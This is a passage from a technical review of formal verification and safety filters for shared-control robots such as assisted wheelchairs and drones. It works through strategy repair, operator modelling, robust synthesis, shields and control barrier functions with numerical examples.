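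Extra moving obstacles are a greater problem than extra floor space. In the 2016 paper, adding a second obstacle to the 8 × 8 grid multiplied the number of states by 36, to 82,944, and the number of possible transitions by 144, to 5.3 million. The greedy method then ran out of memory on a computer with 8 GB. The later paper reports no grid with two obstacles. A computer with more memory would handle this case, but a third obstacle of the same kind would bring the model to about 3 million states, and a hospital corridor can easily contain three moving people.

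The drone study included two moving enemy aircraft on a coarse map. Its 15,625 states are consistent with 25 possible positions for each of the three aircraft. The human strategy completed a leg of the patrol about half the time. To raise that probability to 0.7, the greedy method needed a deviation of 0.418 and took 8 minutes, while the quasiconvex method needed a deviation of only 0.038 and took 12 minutes. When the required probability was 0.9, the greedy method had found no solution after an hour, while the quasiconvex method found one in 13 minutes with a deviation of 0.093.

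Adding a limit on the expected time to reach the next region shows how much each requirement reduces similarity to the operator. The entries below are the deviations from the operator.

| Required probability | No time limit | At most 80 | At most 40 | At most 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.126 | 0.380 |
| 0.9 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.163 | 0.598 |

With a loose time limit of 80, raising the safety requirement from 0.7 to 0.9 adds less than 0.05 to the deviation. Tightening the deadline has a much larger effect. At a safety requirement of 0.7, cutting the limit from 80 to 20 multiplies the deviation by seven. At a deviation of 0.598, some action that the operator would hardly ever choose may have become the usual one, in which case the drone largely follows the program's plan. A designer can use such a table to see which requirement to relax first, which here is clearly the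 deadline. Computing the whole table is practical, since the entries with a time limit took 12 to 15 minutes each.

### Deciding when to hand over control

A natural goal for a switching rule is to minimize the work it gives the person. Fu and Topcu compute their switching rules from three models. One MDP describes what happens when the automatic controller acts, a second describes what happens when the operator acts, and a third describes how the operator's attention, which is needed to take over, responds to the program's requests.

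The table-clearing arm's request to a distracted operator succeeds with probability 0.75. If the arm tries at the same time for a small object, which it picks up with probability 0.85, the chance that it gets both the object and the operator's attention is 0.75 × 0.85, or about 0.64. (The paper gives 0.7225, which is 0.85 × 0.85.) Each step takes 10 units of effort if it leaves the operator attentive and 5 if it doesn't.

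Since the arm can retry after a failure, it will eventually clear the table with probability 1, with or without help, but the operator can make it faster. With one small and one large object, the arm alone needs 3.2 attempts on average, while an operator who was attentive throughout would need 2.4. To account for this difference, Fu and Topcu use a discounted probability, in which each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.98.

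The fastest rule requests the operator's attention at once and hands over control as soon as possible, while the lowest-effort rule leaves everything to the arm. With a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on effort, the program finds a compromise in which the operator still handles the large object, where human skill makes the most difference. When only the small object remains, an attentive operator makes one attempt while the program lets their attention lapse, and the arm takes over if that attempt fails.

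This compromise is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other rule improves speed or effort without worsening the other. The program finds it by weighting the shortfalls from the best achievable speed and the best achievable effort, then minimizing the larger of the two. This covers the range of compromises more evenly than minimizing a weighted sum. Like the repair method, the program solves a linear program over visit counts, but here the counts are discounted.

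The weights don't guarantee any particular level of safety, though, and discounting can favor a riskier route. If one route succeeds 90% of the time and another always succeeds but takes ten steps longer, the delay multiplies the safe route's value by 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, so the program selects the risky one. Designers who need a minimum probability of success have to add it as a constraint or check the finished rule without discounting.

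In a second example, a robot crosses a 5 × 5 grid of pavement, grass, gravel and sand. The automatic controller reaches the intended cell 95% of the time on pavement but only 65% on sand, where the operator manages 80%. The robot must either visit two regions in order or keep returning to a third, and avoid obstacles throughout. The printed formula is weaker than this description because it requires only "always eventually not unsafe", which a robot could satisfy by hitting an obstacle and driving on. For the endless part of such a task, the program first finds the way to keep returning to the required region with the least operator effort, then adds that effort to the effort of getting there.

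### Operators who tire

Fu and Topcu acknowledge that a bored or tired operator may perform worse, but their model leaves this out. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) include it in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*. Their drone watches six points on a road network. It flies itself most of the time, while the operator aims the camera, decides whether the pictures are good enough, and chooses the next road at three of the points.

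The chance of a good picture is 0.9 when the operator's workload is low and 0.8 when it is high. After a set number of pictures, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by a factor such as 0.7. If the two workloads are equally likely, the average falls from 0.85 to 0.595, so the drone needs on average about half an extra circle over each point. A circle takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds about 5 units per point, while flying a single road segment takes 60. Feng and colleagues therefore find that fatigue affects the mission much less than the operator's choice of roads does.

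The program can fit a flight plan to each operator. For one who always avoids restricted zones, the best plan for visiting three of the points uses 8 units of fuel. For another who tends to pick a road through a zone, the best plan uses 5 units but enters the zone. When the program optimizes for both time and risk, the fastest plan takes about 400 time units with an average of 0.75 visits to restricted zones, and avoiding the zones completely takes at least 1,040 time units. The operator can choose any trade-off on the curve between these two, and the program then computes the plan.

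These numbers illustrate the method but are not findings about operators, because Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators. They made up the parameters, following general trends in research on human performance. The model has still been influential. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses it as a textbook example, and *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) extends it to operators who can give only a range for how much time and risk matter to them.

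Feng and colleagues also drop the assumption that the operator's choices follow known probabilities. They model the mission as a game in which the program needs a plan that works whatever the operator chooses. This gives a much stronger guarantee, but the guaranteed expected time can be much longer. If the operator never leaves the choice of road to the drone, it is about 3,500 units, compared with 400 for the fastest plan when the probabilities are known. Designers can choose an intermediate model by specifying how often the operator leaves the choice to the drone, or by allowing a limited set of probabilities instead of a single one.

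### Larger models and unknown goals

The drone's model has only 63 states, but combining it with the operator's workload, fatigue and choices gives about 60,000. According to Feng and colleagues, PRISM can handle MDPs with up to 10 billion states, so size alone doesn't explain why strategy repair struggled with a model of 82,944 states. Finding the best strategy for one goal is a routine calculation, done one state at a time. A repair must keep every action in every state close to the user's while meeting a requirement on the whole trip, so the solver has to handle all the constraints together.

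Recent work handles larger models partly by solving less demanding problems. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025) consider a person and a robot who take turns acting in the same space, each with a task the other doesn't know. In their main example, both place blocks on a 3 × 3 grid. The robot must repeatedly create a pattern with at least four cells filled and no two filled cells side by side, while the person may be trying to fill a diagonal.

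The robot usually has no strategy that works whatever the person does, because the person could keep removing the same block. Fixing a joint plan in advance would force the person to follow it. Gitelson and colleagues instead compute a template for each side that permits many strategies. A template lists actions to avoid, actions to take only a limited number of times, and groups of actions from which the person or robot must keep choosing if the opportunity keeps arising. They show that if both sides stay within their templates, the robot's task succeeds. The person's template is also as permissive as possible, since it allows every course of events in which the robot succeeds.

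The robot picks at random among the actions its template allows, so if one approach keeps failing, it will eventually try another. It counts how often the person departs from their own template and, once the count passes a threshold set by the designers, displays a request, such as to remove a particular block. It always warns the person about actions that would make the robot's task impossible.

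The program took about 6 seconds for the grid's 7,000 states and 3 minutes for a cooking game with 68,000 states. Strategy repair took 28 minutes for 40,000 states, but the two are only loosely comparable because the templates don't involve probabilities, a model of the person's habits, a search for the closest strategy, or blending the person's commands with the robot's.

In the cooking game, a simulated person and the robot made soup together. When both had the same recipe, the robot never needed to make a request. When no soup could satisfy both recipes, they took turns if the threshold was suitable, and about half the soups followed each recipe. When the recipes differed but one soup could satisfy both, frequent requests raised the share of soups that did so to as much as 95%.

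The robot is guaranteed to keep succeeding, but any amount of time can pass between successes. The guarantee also depends on the person eventually doing as the robot asks, whereas strategy repair depends on the person steering as they did in the recordings. With on-screen requests, people can at least see what they must do for the guarantee to hold, but a wheelchair user with a blended joystick has no way of knowing this.

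## Checking what the guarantee assumes about the user and the world

The wheelchair proof covers a modelled user in a modelled room. Anyone who relies on it needs to know how far the real user and room can differ from the models before the guaranteed probability no longer holds. The five-state example is small enough to work this out by hand.

### How much recorded input is enough

Jansen and colleagues require 265 samples of a user's input for an error γ of 0.1, and Cubuktepe and colleagues require 1,060 for an error of 0.05. Both figures follow from setting Hoeffding's bound to 0.01 and solving for the number of samples:

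n = ln(200) / (2γ²).

Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data. (The 2016 paper prints the bound without the square, but its figure of 265 is only correct with it.)

The error here is in the estimate of a single number, the probability that the user satisfies the specification. Both papers define a sample as one command, although Cubuktepe and colleagues also call their 1,060 samples "demonstrations". Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, but each command depends on where the earlier ones took the chair. Whole trips are a safer unit. The shortest route takes 14 moves, so 1,060 commands make up about 75 trips, and 75 independent trips give an error of 0.19 at the same confidence. For an error of 0.05, the user would have to make 1,060 trips, or about 15,000 commands.

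The samples must also come from a user who doesn't change. Suppose someone arrives safely on 90% of trips when rested and 50% when tired. If half the recordings come from each condition, the estimate will be close to 70%. More recordings will make that estimate more precise, but the rate on an evening when the user is tired will still be 50%.

The inequality also does not cover a wrong model of the user. It compares an observed average with the true one, but the human strategy is a full set of action probabilities that a program has fitted to the recordings. Two people can have the same success rate and need different help. In the five-state example, the modelled user takes the risky action half the time in both states and reaches the bad state with probability 0.25. Someone who always takes it in state 0, but only 8.3% of the time in state 1, has the same probability of 0.25. With the assistant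 designed for the modelled user at b = 0.5, the second person reaches the bad state with probability 0.212, just over the limit of 0.21. The excess is tiny here, but Hoeffding's inequality gives no reason to expect a tiny excess in a larger model.

Designers could estimate the action probabilities in each state directly instead of fitting a model. With 1,060 visits to each of the 2,304 states, this would take about 2.4 million commands. IRL needs far fewer because it assumes that a few features explain all the user's choices. If the user also steers around a doormat that the features leave out, more recordings will not correct the IRL model.

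### A user who takes more risks

Neither paper calculates what happens when the assistant meets a different user, but the numbers in the five-state example are enough to do so. The assistant designed for b = 0.5 takes the risky action with probability 0.083. If the user always takes it, the robot does so with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.541, and

chance of the bad state = (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.541)² = 0.258.

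This is well over the limit of 0.21. To meet the limit for every possible user, the designers must assume that the user always takes the risky action. The robot then takes that action with probability b even if the assistant is always careful, so b can be at most 0.291. That is half the 0.582 allowed for the modelled user, who takes the risky action half the time.

The table gives the chance of the bad state for users who take the risky action equally often in both states.

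| User takes the risky action | No assistance | Assistant for the modelled user, b = 0.5 | Always-careful assistant, b = 0.291 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (modelled user) | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.184 |
| 60% | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.189 |
| 80% | 0.314 | 0.238 | 0.199 |
| 100% | 0.360 | 0.258 | 0.210 |

The original assistant still helps every user in the table, but its guarantee holds only for the modelled user. The repair met the limit exactly, so it left no margin for users who take more risks than the modelled one.

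The last column shows the effect of dropping the human model. The modelled user gets more protection than the specification requires, but the robot departs from this user's commands 35% of the time instead of 25%. As an intermediate choice, designers who are confident that the user takes the risky action at most 60% of the time can set b as high as 0.485.

For a larger model, a rough bound requires only an estimate of how much the user differs from the human strategy. Suppose that, in every state, the real and the modelled user would give the same command at least 95% of the time. If b is 0.5 throughout, the difference affects the robot on at most 2.5% of moves. The chance that it affects none of 14 moves is at least 0.975¹⁴, or 70%, so the probability of success can fall by at most 0.30. A guarantee of 0.7 would drop to 0.4. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because the bound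 is calculated as if every differing command caused a crash.

### An experiment with altered operators

In the 2019 preprint of their paper, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested how the assistance depends on the human strategy. They changed the action probabilities in the drone operator's strategy by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, then computed the assistance for each altered strategy.

| Required probability | Largest change to the operator | Largest change to the assistant | Deviation of the repair from the altered operator |
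|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.032 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.036 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.345 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.101 |

They conclude that the size of the repair depends mostly on the required probability and little on the particular operator. The last column supports this conclusion, which is good news for designers who plan to fit the assistance to each operator.

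The experiment doesn't test whether the guarantee still holds when the operator changes, because it never pairs the old assistance with a new operator. Each row uses new assistance, computed in 12 to 13 minutes for that operator. The third column gives some cause for concern, since a change of 0.1 in the operator changed the assistant by as much as 0.27. Much of this follows from the blending formula. If b is 0.5 and the repaired strategy stays the same, the assistant's probabilities have to move as far as the operator's, in the opposite direction. But a large change doesn't prove that the old assistant would fail, because many different assistants can meet the same specification.

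In the missing test, the designers would keep the original assistant, blend it with the altered operator's strategy, and use PRISM to calculate the chance of completing the leg. This would take little computation because, with both strategies fixed, PRISM only has to check a Markov chain and doesn't have to search for a repair. The designers should include alterations chosen to do harm, such as steering towards the enemy aircraft more often, because random ones may largely cancel out over a flight.

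### Users who respond to the help

The wheelchair proof and hindsight optimization both assume that users ignore the help. But some users in the hindsight-optimization experiment relied on the help, and those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's motion.

A user who pushes back can cancel the assistance completely. Suppose the user in the five-state example notices that the robot takes the risky action less often than they want, and compensates until the robot again takes it half the time. If the assistant was designed for b = 0.5, the user has to command the risky action 91.7% of the time to do this. The chance of the bad state then returns to 0.25, its value without assistance.

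The designers could respond by recording this user with the assistance switched on and recomputing the limit on b. For someone who commands the risky action 91.7% of the time, b can be at most 0.318. The user pushes back again by commanding the risky action every time, which makes the chance of the bad state 0.215. A third round lowers b to 0.291, the value that is safe for every user. If the user keeps pushing back, repeated recording gives the same b as dropping the human model at the start. A user who gets used to the help might settle much earlier, which would let the designers keep a higher b.

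Belsare and colleagues report that showing users what the robot intends, through a screen and voice, helped the person and the robot converge faster on a stable shared intent. But these cues also change how people steer, so the recordings used for a proof should come from people who had the same cues.

Assistance can also change how much people's movements vary. Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026), in *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction*, had people push a powered wheelchair from one doorway to another. After each person made 15 unassisted trips, a program averaged the paths and steered the chair towards the average. In one version the steering was equally strong everywhere, and in the other it faded to nothing halfway, where people naturally vary their path most. Performance at the critical points was similar in both, but people felt more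 in control with the second.

According to Kille and colleagues, most assistance based on a model of the user treats people as deterministic and reduces the variation in their behaviour. A safety proof must account for this variation as well as the average. For example, if a wheelchair passes an obstacle with an average gap of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, the chance of contact is 2.3%, assuming the gap is normally distributed. Assistance that changes the standard deviation changes this risk, even if the average gap stays the same.

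Some researchers model the user's response and make use of it. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, consider a user who steers an arm towards the left of two bottles when the right one is the better choice, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. Their model assumes that people remember only the robot's last few steps and judge from these where it is heading. At each step,

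probability of switching to the robot's goal = α × probability, in the user's view, that the robot is heading there.

The user's adaptability, α, ranges from 0 for someone who never switches goals to 1 for someone who always follows the robot. The robot estimates both α and the user's current goal from the joystick input. It receives a reward for the bottle it reaches and a penalty for each step on which it appears to be heading for a different bottle from the user's.

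Suppose the movement takes eight steps, each step of disagreement carries a penalty of 1, the right bottle is worth 5 more than the left, and the user can see at once where the robot is heading. If α is 0.25, going right leads to an average of 3.6 steps of disagreement. That penalty is less than the 5 gained, so the robot goes right. If α is 0.1, the average is 5.7, and for a user who never switches it is 8. Both penalties exceed 5, so the robot does as the user wants.

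In a study with 51 people, human-robot teams performed better with this method than with a robot that always followed the user's preference, and trust in the robot remained high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) attributes the improvement to the many users who adapted to the robot. This is strong evidence against treating the user's strategy as fixed, at least when the robot openly pursues a goal other than the user's.

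The model of adaptation doesn't guarantee safety, because the robot maximizes an expected reward in which the penalty for disagreement is one term. Designers could include the model in a proof, but the states would have to record what the user remembers. If a wheelchair user remembers the chair's last three moves, each in one of four directions, the number of states grows from 2,304 to as many as 147,456. The greedy repair method ran out of memory at 82,944 states. The program also can't observe α directly, which makes the problem a POMDP. The designers would still have to show that real users follow the model.

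### Planning for a range of probabilities

The model of the room can be wrong too. A wet floor or worn tyres would change the chair's 0.7 probability of moving as commanded and its 0.15 probability of slipping to either side. Robust synthesis replaces each number with a range and looks for a strategy that meets the specification for every combination of probabilities within the ranges. The guaranteed chance of success from a state is

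highest, over all actions, of the lowest average chance from the next states, over all permitted probabilities.

To find the lowest average, the program gives every next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to each one's maximum. For example, the range might be 0.6 to 0.8 for the chosen direction and 0.1 to 0.2 for each slip. The chance of success is 0.9 from the cell ahead, 0.8 from the cell on the left and 0.5 from the cell on the right, which is close to the cleaner. The original probabilities give an average of 0.825. In the worst case, the chair slips to each side with probability 0.2, which lowers the average to 0.80. The program repeats this calculation for every state until the values stop changing.

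A loss of 0.025 is small for one step, but such losses accumulate. In the five-state example, suppose each action's probability of leading towards the bad state could be up to 0.05 higher or lower than in the model. The original repair then has a worst-case risk of 0.258, coincidentally the same as the figure for the user who always takes the risky action. To stay within 0.21, the robot can take the risky action only 4.1% of the time instead of 29%. This raises the deviation from the modelled user from 0.209 to 0.459. If the original probabilities were right, the risk is 0.167, well below the limit. If the possible error were 0.06, even a robot that is always careful could exceed the limit, and no strategy would meet the specification.

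The calculation is also pessimistic because it picks the worst probabilities separately in each state. A wheelchair with worn tyres might drift left everywhere, but the calculation assumes it could drift left beside one obstacle and right beside the next. A model that links the errors across states would be less pessimistic but harder to solve.

Designers can use Hoeffding's inequality to set the ranges. For a single probability, 1,060 observations give a range of ±0.05 with 99% confidence. For 100 probabilities to all lie within their ranges with 99% confidence, each needs a confidence of 99.99%, which takes 1,981 observations per probability. Designers can then claim, with 99% confidence after accounting for sampling error, that the strategy meets the specification. This claim still assumes that the cleaner's behavior stays the same as during the observations.

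### A game against the user

Designers can treat the user's commands in a similar way, as the moves of an opponent. If b is fixed and the assistant acts without seeing the current command, the guaranteed chance of success from a state is

b × chance after the worst action + (1 − b) × chance after the best action.

Suppose that, close to the cleaner, the best action succeeds with probability 0.9 and the worst with probability 0.2. The guaranteed probability of success is then 0.55 for b = 0.5 and 0.83 for b = 0.1. Solving this game is easier than strategy repair because the program doesn't have to stay close to a human strategy. The result also covers users who tire, adapt or know the assistant's plan, since it assumes nothing about how they choose their commands.

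The drawback is that the assistant plans for a user who is trying to crash. This imagined user also turns the chair around whenever a longer trip offers more chances to hit the cleaner. Feng and colleagues had a similar result in their drone study, where the guaranteed time was several times longer than the expected time for an operator with known habits.

Combining both kinds of caution can leave the user with almost no control. In the five-state example, a guarantee that holds for every user and for errors of up to 0.05 in the probabilities requires b to be at most 0.041. It is therefore useful to assume limits on the user's behaviour when there is evidence for them. For example, a designer might assume that each of the user's action probabilities is within 0.1 of the human strategy's, and test that assumption with new recordings made while the assistance is on.

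### From the model to the running code

Even with the right user and the right probabilities, the program on the robot may not do what the model describes. For example, Jansen and colleagues define b as the user's share, but the blending formula in their statement of the design problem is misprinted, with b as the assistant's share. In the earlier example of a cell near the cleaner, b is 0.1 and the robot should go up with probability 0.17. A programmer who copied the misprinted formula would get 0.73, and the risk of a crash in that step would be 0.13 instead of 0.03. Tests with b = 0.5 would not reveal the mistake, because the two formulas then agree.

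A machine-checked proof about the code itself can rule out such mistakes, and these proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had historically taken experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs establish that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. They assume that the program is single-threaded and that a model of the processor and operating system is accurate, and they don't rule out other kinds of bugs.

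A robot needs more than software that doesn't crash, because a program with the swapped formula wouldn't crash either. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind proved that the machine code of the messaging protocol Signal has the security properties cryptographers had defined for the protocol. A comparable proof for the wheelchair would show that its program looks up the right probabilities and blends them correctly. It couldn't show that the sensors report the right cell, that the floor is as slippery as the model assumes, or that the user steers as in the recordings.

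A computer checks the Signal proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. It takes as given about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, so errors there have to be found some other way. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They write for a company that does verification work, but independent evidence is consistent with their claim. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for verified programs and found that 80 of its 161 entries had arguably wrong reference specifications, which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

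Software underneath the verified program can also fail. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with unusual inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language used to write the program and prove it correct. A proof about the wheelchair's blending code would likewise need to cover the runtime and the joystick driver, or include their correctness as an explicit assumption.

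## Guarding the robot at run time whatever the user commands

A safety filter checks each command just before the robot carries it out, and changes it only if it would endanger safety. The filter treats commands from a careful driver, a tired driver and a badly trained neural network in the same way. It needs no model of the user, so a safety proof doesn't have to rely on recorded habits, which are a weak basis for one. Planning against the worst possible user leaves people with very little control, and the assistant in that game had to act without seeing the user's command. The filter receives the command before it acts, so harmless commands can pass unchanged.

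The filter has to step in before a collision becomes certain. When a wheelchair is driving at a wall at full speed and is 10 cm away, no command can stop it in time. Designers therefore need to know which states still allow the robot to avoid failure.

### Shields from temporal logic

A shield guards the robot at run time, whatever the user commands, when the robot's model has a finite number of states and the rule is written in temporal logic. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with a charger at one end. Each step uses one unit of charge, whether the robot moves one cell or waits. The rule is "always not (battery empty away from the charger)".

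The program first lists the states that already break the rule. It then adds every state in which all the available actions lead to a state on the list. For example, if the robot has one unit of charge left and is two cells from the charger, even its best move leaves it one cell away with an empty battery. The program repeats this second step until the list stops growing. The list then contains every state in which the charge is lower than the number of cells to the charger.

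At run time, the shield blocks any command that leads to a listed state. If the robot is two cells from the charger with four units of charge left, the user can still drive it one cell further away. With three units left, the same move would leave the robot three cells away with only two units, so the shield blocks it but allows the user to wait or turn back. Every state off the list has at least one action that keeps the robot off the list, so the robot always has a permitted action.

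To enforce rules that depend on what the robot has already done, a shield needs the combined model of robot and automaton. In the grid world of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a robot that has stepped in water must visit a drying tile before it recharges. A shield for this rule blocks the recharging tile while the robot is wet. Sometimes it also has to block the water. Suppose the robot has five units of charge, each move uses one, and a dry route to the charger takes five moves. A route through the water is shorter, but the visit to the drying tile brings it to six. The shield must then block the water, even though stepping into it breaks no rule, because the robot could no longer dry off and reach the charger before its charge ran out.

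Random events are harder to handle. A strict shield allows an action only if the chair stays safe however it slips and wherever the cleaner moves. In a small room, the cleaner could by bad luck follow the chair into a corner, so the list might include every state. In that case, designers can limit the probability of failure instead. In the five-state example, the limit was 0.21, and even a single risky action raises the chance of the bad state to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A shield that blocks every action after which the limit can't be met therefore blocks all risky commands, and overrides the modelled user half the time. The always-careful assistant with b = 0.291 also meets the limit for every user but overrides the modelled user only 35% of the time, so for unavoidable random risks a shield may be no better than blending.

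### Taking over at the edge of the safe set

Reachability analysis does the same job for positions and speeds that change continuously. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, describe the usual method. Designers first define a margin that is negative once the robot has failed, such as the distance to the nearest wall. The value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will have from then on if it does its best to stay safe:

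value of a state = the smaller of its margin now and the highest value the robot can reach at the next step.

The robot can stay safe from any state with a value of zero or more. When a wheelchair is driving straight at a wall, the best it can do is brake as hard as possible, so the value is the gap that remains once it has stopped:

value = distance − speed² / (2 × braking).

At 1 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², the chair needs 0.5 metres to stop. Subtracting this from its distance to the wall gives a value of 0.3 at 0.8 metres and −0.1 at 0.4 metres. At 0.4 metres, the chair has not touched the wall but certainly will.

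The resulting filter leaves the user in full control while the value is positive. When the value reaches zero, the filter takes over completely and carries out the safest action. Oh and colleagues call this a last-resort filter and point out that it gives the user full freedom up to the edge of the safe set. However, the takeover is abrupt and ignores what the user is trying to do.

A filter that works in time steps also has to check one step ahead. Suppose the chair is 0.55 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, and the filter runs every 0.1 seconds. The value is 0.05, so the user's command passes under the rule as Oh and colleagues print it. At the next check, the chair is 0.45 metres from the wall with a value of −0.05, and it is too late to stop. Designers can prevent this by having the filter check the value of the state that the command would lead to.

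### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function makes the filter act earlier and more gently. It limits how much of the safety margin the robot may use up in one step. If h is the margin, the rule is

h after the step ≥ (1 − α) × h now,

where the designers choose α between 0 and 1.

Let h be the distance to the wall in metres, with α = 0.1 and steps of 0.1 seconds. The chair may then cover at most 10% of the remaining distance in each step, so its speed towards the wall can be at most h metres per second. At 1 metre, the limit is 1 m/s, and a command of 0.5 m/s passes unchanged. At 0.2 metres, the filter cuts the same command to 0.2 m/s.

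If the user starts 1 metre from the wall and holds the joystick at 0.5 m/s, the filter does nothing for the first second, then starts to slow the chair at 0.5 metres. One second later the chair is 17 cm from the wall, and a second after that it is 6 cm away. For any sequence of commands, the distance after n steps is at least 0.9ⁿ times the starting distance. This bound is always above zero, which proves that the chair never reaches the wall.

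The filter picks the permitted command closest to the user's. If the chair is 0.2 metres from the wall and the user commands 0.5 m/s towards it and 0.5 m/s along it, the filter reduces only the speed towards the wall. It always lets through a command to back away.

Using the distance as the margin works only if the chair can change speed almost instantly. A chair moving at 2 m/s, 2 metres from the wall, is within the limit, but if it can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres to stop. A valid barrier function must leave at least one permitted command in every safe state, and the distance doesn't meet this condition for this chair. Oh and colleagues prove that the value from reachability analysis meets it, so designers can use that value as h. The value also preserves the whole safe set, whereas hand-designed barrier functions often exclude some safe states.

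The table compares this filter with the last-resort filter for the chair that brakes at up to 1 m/s². In each row, the chair is moving towards the wall at 1 m/s and the user commands it to continue.

| Distance to the wall | Last-resort filter | Barrier filter on the value, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | no braking | no braking |
| 1.0 m | no braking | 0.49 m/s² |
| 0.8 m | no braking | 0.69 m/s² |
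| 0.5 m | 1 m/s² (full) | 1 m/s² (full) |

The barrier filter starts to brake almost a metre earlier, so it intervenes more often but more gently. Because the chair has already slowed down when it reaches 0.5 metres, the user should rarely feel the full brakes. A larger α delays the braking. With α = 1, the rule requires only that the next state be safe, so the filter again brakes at the last moment.

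### What a filter leaves open

A filter keeps the robot safe but doesn't ensure that the task gets done. If the user keeps pushing towards the wall, the chair ends up stuck a few centimetres from it. A shield has the same limitation. A shield that enforces "eventually exit" intervenes only when the exit is about to become unreachable, because until then the user may still go there later, however long they drive around the room. To guarantee a 0.7 probability of arrival, designers still need a model of the user, or an assistant with enough control to drive there itself.

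Assistance that has no information about the task can't pursue the wrong goal. Broad, Murphey and Argall describe such assistance in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, where it adds input only when safety is at stake. They also use it to train people, and combine it with imitation learning to produce programs that repeat new behaviours without a person.

The proof requires a correct model of how the robot moves, though some errors matter less than others. A chair that always moves 15% faster than commanded uses up 11.5% of its remaining margin per step instead of 10%, and still never touches the wall. A steady drift is worse. If the floor slopes and the chair rolls towards the wall 5 cm/s faster than commanded, a user who keeps pushing will hit the wall 2.3 seconds after the filter starts to slow the chair. Subtracting 5 cm from the measured distance would be just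 enough to prevent this, but the designers have to know how large the drift can be.

These filters also need assumptions about everyone except the user. Oh and colleagues call the conditions under which a robot must operate safely its operational design domain. For their racing filter, they assumed that other drivers would not try to cause a crash. Any car can swerve into the one beside it, so a filter that guarded against this would make overtaking impossible. They therefore state that they cannot guarantee that cars won't collide. A wheelchair filter for a busy corridor involves the same choice, since a chair that had to be safe from any movement a pedestrian could make might never set off.

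Exact reachability analysis is also limited to small models. The usual programs calculate the value at every point of a grid, and according to Oh and colleagues, even the best can typically handle at most six continuous dimensions. With 50 points per dimension, a grid for the chair's distance and speed has 2,500 points, and a six-dimensional grid has about 16 billion. An arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would have about 6 × 10²³ points.

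### Replacing the exact value with a network

For a race car, Oh and colleagues needed far more than six dimensions. Their filter receives 133 numbers at each step, including speed, tyre slip and the distance to the track's edges. They trained a neural network to estimate Q(x, u), the smallest future margin if the car takes action u in state x and then does its best to stay safe. The filter picks the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

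Q(x, u) ≥ (1 − α) × V(x),

where V(x) is the highest Q of any action in that state. An ordinary barrier filter needs equations of motion to predict the margin after a step. Here the network's estimate takes their place, so the filter works with a racing simulator whose physics is a black box.

The network learned by trial and error in this simulator. The margin was the distance to the track's edge or to the nearest car, whichever was smaller. After each failure, the simulator put the car back on the track at a standstill, where little can go wrong, so the researchers had another program bring the car up to racing speed and then push it into dangerous situations. Training took more than three weeks and 12.8 million steps on a single computer.

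With the exact Q, the safety proof has two steps. First, the safest action always satisfies the condition because its Q equals V(x), so at least one action always passes the filter. Second, any action that satisfies the condition leads to a state with a value of at least (1 − α) × V(x), which is nonnegative if V(x) is. Both steps rely on the equation linking each state's value to the values of the states that follow it, and a trained network satisfies this equation only approximately.

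An overestimate is dangerous. If the wheelchair is 0.45 metres from the wall at 1 m/s, its true value is −0.05. If the network estimates 0.05 instead, the filter would let the user drive into this state, from which nothing can prevent the collision. An underestimate of the same size only makes the filter brake too early. Oh and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on the validity of the learned function, which they did not aim to establish. Their evidence for safety is a failure rate close to zero among the 29 people who drove with this filter in the simulator.

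They mention several ways to check such a network, including a statistical test. Designers can draw states at random from those the network rates as safe, let the robot do its best to avoid failure from each, and count the failures. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the designers can be 99% confident that at most 0.46% of such states lead to failure. This figure depends on how they drew the states. A driver who likes to take one bend too fast may spend much more than 0.46% of the time in states that lead to failure.

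Another method is formal verification, where a program tries to prove the barrier condition for a whole region of states, for example by dividing the region into small boxes and bounding the network's output over each. This covers states that sampling would miss, but it requires a model of how the car moves, which the racing filter was designed to work without.

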